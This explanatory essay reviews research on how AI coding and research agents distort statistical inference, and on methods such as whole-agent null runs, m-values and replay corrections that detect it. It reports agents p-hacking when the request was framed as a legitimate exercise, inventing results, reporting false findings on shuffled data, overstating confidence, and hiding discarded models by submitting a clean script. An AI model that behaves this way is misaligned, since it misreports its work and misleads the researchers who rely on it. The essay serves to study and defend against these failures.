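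*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an agent studying whether a higher minimum wage affects employment. Suppose it looks at teenagers and adults, sees a larger change among teenagers and tests only them. If the minimum wage has no effect, and the estimates for the two groups are independent and equally precise, the agent always tests the group with the smaller p-value. At the 5% level, its chance of a false finding is then 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A Bonferroni correction based on the agent's log would change nothing, because the log would show only one test.

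### Why shuffling the final analysis does not help

Suppose the p-value for teenagers is 0.03. A permutation test of the reported analysis shuffles which regions raised the minimum wage, recomputes the estimate for teenagers each time, and again gives a p-value of about 0.03. But the agent reported teenagers because that group stood out, and this test doesn't repeat that selection. A fair test would compute the estimates for both groups after each shuffle and keep the larger result, which gives a p-value of 1 − 0.97², or 0.059.

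A choice between two groups is easy to code, but a research agent makes dozens of choices, many of them in its reasoning before it writes the final script. Rerunning that script with shuffled labels doesn't repeat those choices. Repeating them requires a whole-agent null run, in which the agent starts again from the beginning on data without the signal.

Agents sometimes correct for multiple testing without being asked. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this doesn't restore the intended error rate, because the agent also used the data to decide which tests to count. Suppose an agent explores 100 independent analyses of pure noise, writes up the best three and applies a Bonferroni correction for three tests. The threshold is 0.05/3, or about 0.0167, and the chance that at least one of the 100 p-values falls below it is 81%.

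### Same data, different answers

Human researchers disagree a lot when they analyze the same data separately. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, a slight tendency in the other direction, to 2.93. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams one set of brain scans and nine hypotheses, and no two teams analyzed the scans the same way.

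Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They recorded the teams' choices and used them to try to explain why the results varied. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) objected that much of the disagreement in the red-card study came from a vague question, which the teams interpreted differently. One team might estimate whether darker-skinned players get more red cards overall, and another whether they get more than lighter-skinned players in the same position and league. Both could be right, and if so, a more precise question would shrink the spread in the teams' results.

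An experimenter can test this objection with agents by fixing the quantity to estimate and repeating the study thousands of times. Bertran and colleagues did so with three datasets: the red-card data, American election surveys, and a randomized trial of AI assistance for programmers. They used two Claude and two Qwen models from 2025. Each agent received a hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to report, and made all other choices itself.

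An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 (67%). The experimenters added this step because some agents in the pilot invented their results, and others recalled the published red-card finding without analyzing the data.

The runs that passed still disagreed. Agents used the election data to study whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology better, and the estimates from these runs ranged from negative to positive. The agents had chosen different regression methods, numbers of background variables, and ways of calculating standard errors and combining election years. So, at least among agents, answering different questions can't explain all of the spread.

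### Steering an agent towards a result

Bertran and colleagues also varied the prompt. Some versions described the hypothesis neutrally, as plausible, or as implausible (the sceptical prompt), while others encouraged the agent, mildly or strongly, to look for supporting results. Agents given the strongest encouragement supported the hypothesis more often than those given the sceptical prompt, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 in the programming trial. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Results also depended on the choice of model.

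The auditor caught many of the runs that had searched for a result:

| Model | Failed audit, neutral prompt | Failed audit, strongest encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 84% |

Removing the failed runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it. About half of the strongly encouraged Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs passed an audit by the same model, which had access to their complete transcripts. A reader with only the final report would presumably catch fewer flawed runs.

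Asher and colleagues (February 2026) ran 640 sessions on four published papers with null or near-null results to test whether Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, would p-hack. The agents mostly refused plain requests to p-hack, but when the same search was presented as a legitimate statistical exercise, they carried it out and reported inflated estimates. The weakness is in the agents' refusals more than in their statistics, since they evidently recognized p-hacking when it was called that.

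In both studies, agents needed explicit encouragement to shift their results far. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, produced large differences in results by giving agents a belief and telling them to analyze the data rigorously. They chose four disputed questions: the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance of two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one side's belief and 20 received the other side's. Each agent had to fit ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then choose one of the 100 as its main finding.

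On immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 of the human teams, whose members had stated their views beforehand. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration human teams differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage point of immigrants in the population. The corresponding gap for agents was 0.020, which is 72% of the human gap before rounding. But the gap in statistical significance, measured on the Z scale (the estimate divided by its standard error), was 5.7 for agents and 0.6 for humans.

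The agents' gap also persisted when everyone had to estimate the same quantity, which is further evidence that vague questions alone don't explain it. The gap was still 0.008 in a dataset with the immigration figures shuffled among countries and years.

In the logs, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between them grew with each round, and again when each agent picked its main finding. At one point, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent had essentially the same small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent treated them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted them and added a correction. Either response is defensible, but the agents differed in which results they questioned.

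This may explain why beliefs mattered more here than in Bertran's experiment. An agent that must fit 100 models has far more chances to act on a belief than one that fits only a few. If that is right, larger budgets will make agents easier to steer by accident. The 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

Reviewing the finished analyses would not have solved the problem. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 (86%), and its pass rate did not differ significantly between the opposing beliefs. Human experts reviewed 40 of the analyses, three to each, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The experts often disagreed with each other, so the exact share is uncertain, but they too found sound analyses on both sides.

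### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for multiverse value, a number that describes how unusual a result is among the analyses somebody could have run on the same data. A p-value instead compares the result with what the same analysis could give on hypothetical new data.

Let A be a complete set of analytical choices, drawn at random from a distribution Π of defensible ones. Let T(A) be the result it gives on the real data, and t₀ the result under examination. Then

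m = 2 × min{Pr[T(A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(A) ≥ t₀]}

For example, if 66 of 4,392 defensible analyses gave a result at least as negative as the reported one, m would be 2 × 66/4,392, or about 0.03. The factor of 2 is included because the result could have been extreme in either direction.

Nobody can list every defensible analysis, so Agentic Bootstrap estimates Π from the work of agents:

1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers who favour each side, plus a neutral one.
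2. Several agents per description analyze the data and log every model they fit, including those they would normally discard.
3. AI reviewers repair or remove the analyses with serious errors.
4. The code calculates where the reported result falls among the rest.

For the immigration question, 60 agents produced about 6,000 analyses at a cost of about $100, and 4,392 of them were kept. The middle 95% of their Z values ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of effect sizes covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own 95% confidence interval, so a reader who saw only one interval would have missed most of the uncertainty.

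Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. Of these, 13.5% had m below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams' results had been typical of the agents' set. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

That is plausible, but humans may also analyze data differently from agents. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that no agent had tried. In finance, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026, *AI “Errors”*) had AI models repeat an experiment that 164 human teams had done, and the models' results had a different distribution. A human team's result can therefore fall in the tail of the agents' distribution even if the team did not select among analyses. The m-values do not seem to depend much on which agent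 produces them, though. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the distribution with Codex instead of Claude Code, the m-values of 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of 0.05.

Miao and colleagues read the m-value together with the p-value, and treat a result as fragile when both are small. They do this because the m-value alone does not establish whether an effect is real. A result with a small m-value may come from the only analysis that handles a serious bias correctly. If chance has produced a correlation in the data, most analyses will find it, so the reported result will have a large m-value even though there is no real effect.

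### Running every analysis

A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. With three ways to measure the outcome, two rules for excluding people, four sets of background variables and two statistical models, there are 48 combinations. A specification curve plots the 48 estimates from smallest to largest and shows which choices produced each one.

The plot does not show whether the results as a whole could be due to chance. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) proposed a permutation test for that:

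1. List the analyses and run them all on the real data.
2. Summarize the results in one number, such as the median estimate or the number of significant results in the predicted direction.
3. Shuffle the supposed cause, rerun the whole list and calculate the same number.
4. Repeat this, say, 500 times, and calculate the p-value as in any other permutation test.

Suppose 18 of the 48 analyses are significant, when the average with no effect would be 2.4. All 48 use much the same data, so a fluke in one tends to appear in many, and a count as high as 18 is more likely to occur by chance than if the analyses were independent. If 40 of the 500 shuffles produce 18 or more significant results, the p-value is (40 + 1)/(500 + 1), or 0.082.

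A permutation test over all the models an agent logged accounts for the analyses that a test of the final one misses, provided that the list of models doesn't depend on the results. Agents tend to break that condition. In Miao's experiment, each agent chose its next ten models after seeing how the earlier ones had turned out, so the test would wrongly treat the list as fixed in advance. It is safer to have agents draw up the list from a description of the variables, before they can see any outcomes.

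The shuffle also has to keep linked observations together, such as several scans of one person. Miao's dataset has about 152,000 survey respondents but only about 107 combinations of country and survey year, and everyone within a combination has the same immigration figures. So Miao and colleagues rightly shuffled the figures among combinations rather than respondents. As in the flu-vaccine example, even the correct shuffle can't detect a bias shared by all the analyses, such as an unmeasured difference between countries.

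### When there are too many results

Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad warned in 2021 that a multiverse can become an analytic "black hole" if nobody justifies the options in it. A specification curve weights every analysis equally. If an agent includes ten versions of a bad measure and one version of a good one, the bad measure makes up ten elevenths of the curve, and the median can show no effect even when there is one.

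The immigration data show how this can happen even when every analysis passes review. Models that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative results, while models that used the number arriving more often gave positive ones. The two measures arguably address different questions, since people may respond to new arrivals differently from long-settled neighbours. The median of the whole curve, −0.0017, does not answer either question. Auspurg and Brüderl's objection applies to agents as well as to human teams, and the remedy in both cases is to decide which question the claim is about and draw a separate curve for it.

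The blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) raises a practical question: "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?" The multiverse supplies thousands of results, each with a plausible justification, so a researcher who wants a particular answer can easily find one that supports it. In Miao's study, a machine-learning model could predict the sign of an estimate quite well from the analysis choices alone, and somebody could use such a model to pick the choices that give the desired sign. This is easier to detect if the researcher publishes the full curve.

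### Recording the paths

Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE to identify the choices analysts actually made, without relying on a list of expected choices. It uses language models to go through each final script line by line, extract the decisions and match them to the written report. It then groups decisions that do the same thing under different names. It treats two options as alternatives at the same fork if a competent analyst could not do both in the same script, and otherwise assigns them to different forks.

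ForkSCOPE extracted 3,946 decisions from 204 of Bertran's agent runs on the red-card data and the scripts of 19 human teams, then sorted them into 317 forks. Most forks came up in only a few analyses, but 17 came up in at least a quarter of them and had a meaningful split between options. The method for calculating standard errors, a technical choice that many readers would skip, had the strongest link to whether an agent declared the hypothesis supported.

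Written reports are a poor substitute for the code. ForkSCOPE recovered about 64% of the agents' decisions from their reports alone, and about 53% of the human teams'. Between 7% and 9% of decisions were "silent", appearing in the code but not in the report. This share is uncertain, because it roughly doubled in one comparison when Balaji and colleagues used a different model to read the reports. The number of forks also varied between about 281 and 317 when they repeated the grouping on identical input, although the common forks were stable.

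ForkSCOPE can't reveal everything an agent tried, because it reads only the script the agent delivered. An agent that fits 40 models, deletes 39 and submits a clean script will look like one that fitted a single model. Catching this requires a log that the computing environment writes and the agent can't edit. A reporting rule could then base its count of tests on that log. ForkSCOPE's viewer sensibly guards against cherry-picking by showing which forks matter to the outcome but not which option pushes the result in which direction, so people have to judge the options on their merits.

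Readers benefit from seeing even a few of the alternatives. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed AI-generated results to 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts. Each person guessed the answer to a question, saw either one extreme result or several results with the choices behind them, and then guessed again. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the extreme result, with 0 for no movement and 1 for adopting it completely. Showing several results reduced this movement by 0.28. People also ended up closer to the median result, but they spent more than two minutes longer on the display and found it more demanding.

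Nine results gave only a little more benefit than three, which helps with the worry about overload. But it matters who picks the three. This study showed the lowest, the median and the highest, whereas an agent free to choose could show three that agree. People moved towards the middle, but their stated ranges of plausible values barely widened, even though the results they saw ran from negative to positive. Few people thought of alternatives unaided; only six of the 48 named a specific variable or model when asked what they would try next.

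### Correcting the final p-value

Using a stricter significance threshold is the simplest way to allow for analyses nobody recorded. *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking* (2026) models researchers who p-hack and adapt when the threshold changes. Using figures from medical science, it recommends testing at one fifth of the usual level, so 0.05 becomes 0.01. That threshold is probably too lenient for agents. In 100 independent tries on noise, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.01 is 63%. An agent's tries overlap, which lowers that chance, but the agent can make far more than 100 of them.

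Held-out data give better protection. The researcher hides part of the dataset, lets the agent search the rest freely, and runs the chosen analysis once on the hidden part. Since the agent never saw that part, its choices can't have depended on chance patterns there, and an ordinary test keeps its 5% error rate. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) combines held-out data with a log of the whole search. Its agents looked for better ways to combine economic forecasts and found methods that improved on the original study's benchmarks.

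Hiding half the data from the agent reduces statistical power. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect in the full dataset has only about a 51% chance in half of it. The protection also ends once the agent learns the result on the hidden data and tries again.

Gunsilius and colleagues keep the full dataset and correct the p-value by replaying the agent. They reset it, run it many times on random subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They also run that analysis on every subsample, to see whether the agent chooses it more often when it gives a small p-value. The selection multiplier, λ, is the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at least as small as the reported one, divided by the rate at which it chooses the analysis overall. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ times the original.

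In the minimum-wage example, the agent chooses teenagers half the time overall, but 98.5% of the time when the p-value for teenagers is 0.03 or less. The ratio of these rates, λ, is 1.97. Multiplying 0.03 by λ gives a corrected p-value of 0.059, which matches the result of the permutation test that repeated the choice. An agent that always chose teenagers would have a λ of 1 and need no correction.

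Gunsilius and colleagues gave four frontier agents simulated data with no effects and asked them for a compelling finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result least often, 54% of the time. GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate was 98%. The correction reduced the rates to near 5%.

On real data, the agents differed in how much the results influenced their choice of analysis. With a well-known minimum-wage dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis consistently. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Applying that multiplier raises a p-value of 0.05 to about 0.12. The replay is therefore still needed when an agent reports that it searched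 carefully.

The method needs many extra runs, an agent with stable habits, and a final script that matches the agent's description of it. It also assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data. If the researcher reads the first result and asks the agent to try something else, replaying the agent reproduces only part of the selection.

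## What research agents conclude from data with no signal

The replay method of Gunsilius and colleagues corrects one p-value at a time. A whole-agent null run answers a broader question: how often would this agent, given this prompt, report a finding if there were nothing to find? It tests the entire agent as if it were a single statistical procedure:

1. Remove the signal from the dataset, for instance by shuffling the column that holds the supposed cause.
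2. Start a fresh copy of the agent on the altered data, with the same prompt, tools and budget as in the real run and no access to earlier runs.
3. Record its conclusion in a form that code can compare, such as a yes or no, or a score.
4. Repeat this many times with new shuffles, and run the agent many times on the real data too.
5. Compare the two sets of conclusions.

Suppose an agent rates the evidence for an effect at 85 out of 100 on the real data, and at least that high in 3 of 99 null runs. The usual permutation formula gives a p-value of (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. This p-value accounts for every choice the agent made, logged or not. Like any permutation test, this one requires exchangeability, which holds when the shuffled column is the treatment in a simple randomized experiment.

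The share of null runs that report a finding is also useful by itself as an estimate of the agent's false-positive rate. If 5 of 100 null runs report a finding, the rate is probably between 2% and 11%. Twenty null runs without a finding are only limited evidence of a low rate, because an agent with a false-positive rate of 14% would produce the same result about one time in 20.

### One agent on 11 datasets

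Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, ran OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.2-Codex model on 11 datasets from BLADE, a benchmark that pairs data from published studies with research questions. The agent answered each question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They made null data by shuffling every column independently, which breaks all links between variables. For each dataset, they ran the agent 100 times on null data and 100 times on real data, for a total of 2,200 runs.

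They also varied the runs in ways that shouldn't change a careful analyst's answer. In some runs, they added irrelevant columns, made the column names generic or swapped the names. In others, they began the question with a strong statement that the answer was yes, or that it was no. Swapped names could well mislead a person too. The type of change explained less than 6% of the variance in scores for any dataset, so most of the spread came from running the agent again.

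Rewolinski and colleagues then applied two checks. The Yes check tests whether the agent's average score on the real data is reliably above 50. They drew 10,000 random samples, with replacement, from the 100 real-data scores. The p-value is roughly the share of samples whose average is 50 or less, and a dataset passes if its p-value is below 0.05.

The Overlap check asks whether the agent behaves differently on real data and on noise. It estimates a smooth curve for the distribution of scores on each and measures the area that the two curves share:

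OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_null(x)) dx

An overlap of 0 means the scores are completely separate, and 1 means they are indistinguishable. As a rough example, suppose that 80% of null scores are low, 20% are middling and none are high, while the shares for the real data are 10%, 30% and 60%. Adding the smaller share at each level (10% + 20% + 0%) gives an overlap of 0.30, which would fail because it is above the limit of 0.2 set by Rewolinski and colleagues.

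| Question | Average score, shuffled data | Average score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned soccer players get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.07 | Both |
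| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location decide contests between monkey groups? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic people read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.68 | Neither |
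| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on the majority vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.84 | Neither |

Six of the 11 datasets therefore lack a well-supported yes. On the five that failed both checks, however, the agent mostly answered no on the real data, which is reasonable if it found little evidence. On shuffled data, its average score was below 32 for every dataset. The prompt probably helped, because it told the agent to answer no when a relationship was not statistically significant.

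Trusting a single run is risky. For each of the 11 datasets, one run on the real data could produce a yes, and a user who runs the agent only once can't tell whether that run was typical. Even passing both checks doesn't make a single run reliable. On the mortgage question, the scores averaged 53.5 with a standard deviation of 16.4. If their distribution was roughly bell-shaped, about four runs in ten would have scored below 50.

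The mortgage data passed the Yes check because 100 runs give a precise estimate of the agent's average score. With the same average and spread but only 25 runs, the p-value would have been about 0.15 instead of 0.02. The p-value in this check measures how consistently the agent says yes, not how strong the evidence about mortgages is.

A human expert working with the agent may not catch an unusual run. In a randomized trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 causal inference practitioners analyzed data with a coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The practitioners chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent.

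For eight of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs were usually enough to reach the same classification as all 100. The red-card question needed about 15 runs, and the mortgage question about 100. With only two or three runs, the Yes check can mislead. If all of them happen to score above 50, every resample does too, and the p-value comes out at about 0.0001 whatever the true answer is.

Rewolinski and colleagues also ran positive controls, using artificial outcomes in which the other variables explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variance. At 0%, all 11 datasets failed both checks. Adding signal generally raised the scores and reduced the overlap, except for two questions where the real relationship was the opposite of the one asked about. When they used the 1% data as the null instead of pure noise, the soccer and mortgage datasets no longer passed, because the agent tended to answer yes even at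 1%. This stricter null suits decisions that depend on the size of an effect, such as whether to hire more teachers.

### How the agent got a yes from shuffled data

Rewolinski and colleagues read the explanations for the strong yes answers on shuffled data and traced the vast majority to two causes. One was misreading p-values. In a shuffled version of the data on affairs, 24.7% of people with children had had an affair in the past year, compared with 25.7% of people without. The agent's two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, but it concluded that having children makes affairs less likely and scored the evidence at 80.

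The other cause was running several tests and relying on the most favourable. In the shuffled data on children from eight places, the agent found no effect of age and no difference between places in whether children copied others at all. But in its model of whether they followed the majority, the smallest p-value for a place was about 0.006. The agent scored the evidence at 70 and wrote of "strong evidence for cultural variation". Each of its two models compared seven places with an eighth, making 14 comparisons in total. If these were independent, at least one p-value that small would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

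A separate analysis of ten of the datasets found that the agent's choice of main variables was the most stable step and its conclusion the least. So the agent may run much the same regression twice and interpret the result differently. Human analysts also differ in their conclusions. Three data scientists scored the 29 human reports from the red-card study on the same scale, and 76% were rated a yes, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The human scores were more spread out.

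Asking for a confidence rating did not identify the unstable runs. A second instance of the same model read each finished analysis and estimated how many of 100 slightly different reruns would give a more positive answer. The correlation between this estimate and the true share was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on null data. These correlations may understate the model's ability. If nearly all the runs for a dataset score between 68 and 72, a given run's rank is mostly luck, and no reviewer could predict it. Still, most of the estimates fell between 30 and 70, so they would have been little use as a warning.

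### When the request is for a finding

BLADE's questions can be answered with a no, but many real requests invite the agent to find something. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behaviours, all random noise, and asked Claude Code whether the data held any interesting patterns. It reported that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019) and drew a graph. When Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust, the agent counted about 25 tests, corrected for multiple comparisons and withdrew the finding.

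A new session on the same data reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001). It also claimed that the link between screen time and walking reverses with age, and explained why each pattern might matter for public health or survey design. A Bonferroni correction for 25 tests would raise the p-value for the gap between women and men only to 0.0025, so the question that undid the earlier finding might not have undone this one. The first session said it had compared all the groups but didn't mention the gap between women and men, so at least one of the two accounts is probably wrong. This is one anecdote about one dataset, but it shows how persuasive the explanations can be, and that the agent could correct for multiple tests but did so only when challenged.

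Gunsilius and colleagues measured the effect of such requests on newer models. Besides the simulated data, they used data from three published experiments. In two, they shuffled the treatment column, and in the third they added a column for a treatment that nobody had received. They left the rest of the data unchanged. They asked GPT-6-Luna for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, and it reported a significant result in 99 of 102 datasets.

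The false findings came from the agent choosing the outcome, subgroup and model after seeing the results, not from errors in its statistics. In the simulated version of this experiment, the researchers ran the agents' finished programs on new data without any effects, and the programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. A reviewer who checked only the final code would have found nothing wrong with it.

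Agents with fewer choices produce fewer false findings. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), 11 models each analyzed 240 experiments with no treatment effect. Over ten rounds, they saw every p-value but could change only how the analysis adjusted for background variables. Their false-positive rates ranged from 9.6% to 12.5%. When the models had to fix each round's analysis before the next batch of data arrived, the rates fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%.

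Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave each agent 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. The agent had to say whether its forecasting model would beat the historical average, and it could answer that none would. In 110 samples with nothing to predict, Claude Opus 5.5 claimed success in 34%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44% and the older open model Qwen3-32B in 35%. A conventional regression test with a correction for multiple testing gave a false positive in 8%. These samples were unusually misleading, since about half of the main group contained a predictor that looked significant before correction, compared with 39% of samples with no signal in general. But the agents and the conventional test were run on the same samples, so this does not explain the gap between their false positive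 rates.

Liu then added a sentence to the prompt, instructing the agents to claim success only if they would reject the null hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, taking into account every model they had tried. The second pair of columns below shows how often the agents detected a weak but real predictor that explained 1% of the variation in returns.

| Model | False findings, no rule | False findings, with rule | Detections, no rule | Detections, with rule |
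|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The figures for Sol and Terra without the rule differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from a fresh set of runs. The rule nearly eliminated false findings, but it made Sol and Terra too conservative. A conventional test with a 1% false-positive rate would have found the real predictor about 25% of the time, far more often than either of them did. Opus found it at least as often as a test with a similar false-positive rate would have. Sol would have ranked first on null runs alone, even though it missed 94% of the real effects with the rule. Anyone who uses null runs to choose a model or a prompt therefore needs positive controls as well.

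The newer models are still inconsistent and overconfident. When Liu ran the commercial agents three times on the same null sample, all three conclusions agreed in 70% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. When they claimed success, Opus put the chance that its model would beat the average at 59%, Sol at 69% and Terra at 66%. Their models did so only 41%, 48% and 35% of the time, respectively.

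Newer models seem harder to steer with a political belief. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment, in which agents reached results that matched their assigned views. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect of immigration on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view.

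Claims about earlier research still have a large effect. In another of Liu's experiments, Sol claimed success 19% of the time when told that prediction was very unlikely to work, and 59% when told that earlier research had found a real signal. Most of those samples did contain a signal, and it is reasonable to expect more success when earlier research supports it. But the encouraging claim also increased false findings in the samples without a signal.

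### Testing the claims of an AI scientist

Rerunning an entire agent hundreds of times isn't always possible, but an outsider can still test its individual claims against a null model. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, did this for Kosmos, a system that searches the literature, analyzes data and proposes hypotheses. They rebuilt its analyses for three hypotheses about the effects of radiation:

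- **DNA repair.** Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-damage genes before irradiation would respond differently through p53, a protein that helps to control the reaction to damage. It named five damage genes.
- **Two regulators.** It proposed that the activity of the genes OGT and CDO1 predicts how strongly groups of other genes respond to radiation in breast cancer cells.
- **Prostate cancer.** It proposed that the average activity of 12 genes predicts whether the cancer returns after treatment.

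Each null model replaced the genes Kosmos had named with random ones from the same data:

| Claim | Data | Result for Kosmos's genes | Null model | Share of null at least as extreme | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA repair | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 10,000 random sets of five genes | 75.6% | Failure |
| OGT | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 10,000 random genes | 34.1% | Not supported |
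| CDO1 | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 10,000 random genes | 0.39% | Success |
| Prostate cancer, ranking of patients | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 5,000 random sets of 12 genes | 1.66% | Ambiguous |
| Prostate cancer, size of effect | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 5,000 random sets of 12 genes | 37.4% | Ambiguous |

Nusrat and Nusrat count one success (CDO1), one failure and one ambiguous result. All three verdicts need some qualification.

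The DNA-repair hypothesis is described as refuted, but four cell lines could hardly have supported it either. There are 24 ways to rank four items, and 18 of them (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other, almost exactly the share found with random genes. Even a perfect correlation in either direction would occur by chance in two of the 24 rankings (8.3%). This suggests that Kosmos drew its claim from too little data to test it.

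The evidence for CDO1 is weaker than it appears from the 0.39% figure, which compares CDO1 with a gene picked at random. Kosmos picked CDO1 after analyzing the same data. If Kosmos had in effect searched 20,000 genes, about 78 would have had a correlation this strong. Testing CDO1 in new cell lines would show whether the correlation is real, and Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that reusing the original data is a limitation.

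For the prostate signature, concordance is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the score ranks correctly, so 0.5 is guessing. The hazard ratio measures how much the risk of recurrence rises for each additional unit of the score. A conventional test of the signature's hazard ratio gave a p-value of 0.007, but over a third of random signatures had an effect at least as large. That comparison is flawed because the score was the plain average of gene activity, and a random signature whose scores vary less between patients will have a larger hazard ratio for the same ability to separate them. Concordance does not depend on the score's units, so it is probably the fairer comparison, and it favours Kosmos.

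Random genes are also a rather easy null model to beat, because related genes rise and fall together, so the average of 12 related genes varies more than the average of 12 unrelated ones. Fulcher and colleagues found the same problem with brain maps. Nusrat and Nusrat mention it and suggest null models that preserve more of the structure among genes. Their audit also can't show how often Kosmos would report a discovery in shuffled data, because they tested its claims and did not rerun the system.

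### Errors a null run can miss

Some mistakes make an analysis look better than it is without producing false findings from noise. The most important is leakage, where a predictive model gets information it wouldn't have in real use. An October 2026 study of 220 data-science tasks found at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation, in most of the agents' solutions. Stronger models and more elaborate agent software did not remove the problem, and solutions with leakage tended to report higher accuracy. These findings come from SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a digest with AI-written summaries, so some details may be inaccurate.

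More specialized tests found similar problems. In *LeakBench* (2026), agents modeling patients' risks chose leaking variables when the objective rewarded them. In *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), eight of 79 medical survival models mishandled patients whose follow-up had ended early, for example by counting them as dead. All eight still beat the simple baseline, so the headline score did not reveal the error.

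Whether a null run catches leakage depends on where the leak is. Suppose an agent uses all the patients to pick the 20 genes most closely linked to a disease, and only then sets some patients aside for testing. Its model will appear to predict even shuffled diagnoses, because the test patients' data influenced the choice of genes, so a null run would reveal the mistake. A null run would miss the leak if one of the variables were a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis. Shuffling the diagnoses breaks their link with the drug, so accuracy falls to chance, even though the model trained on the real diagnoses would fail on new patients.

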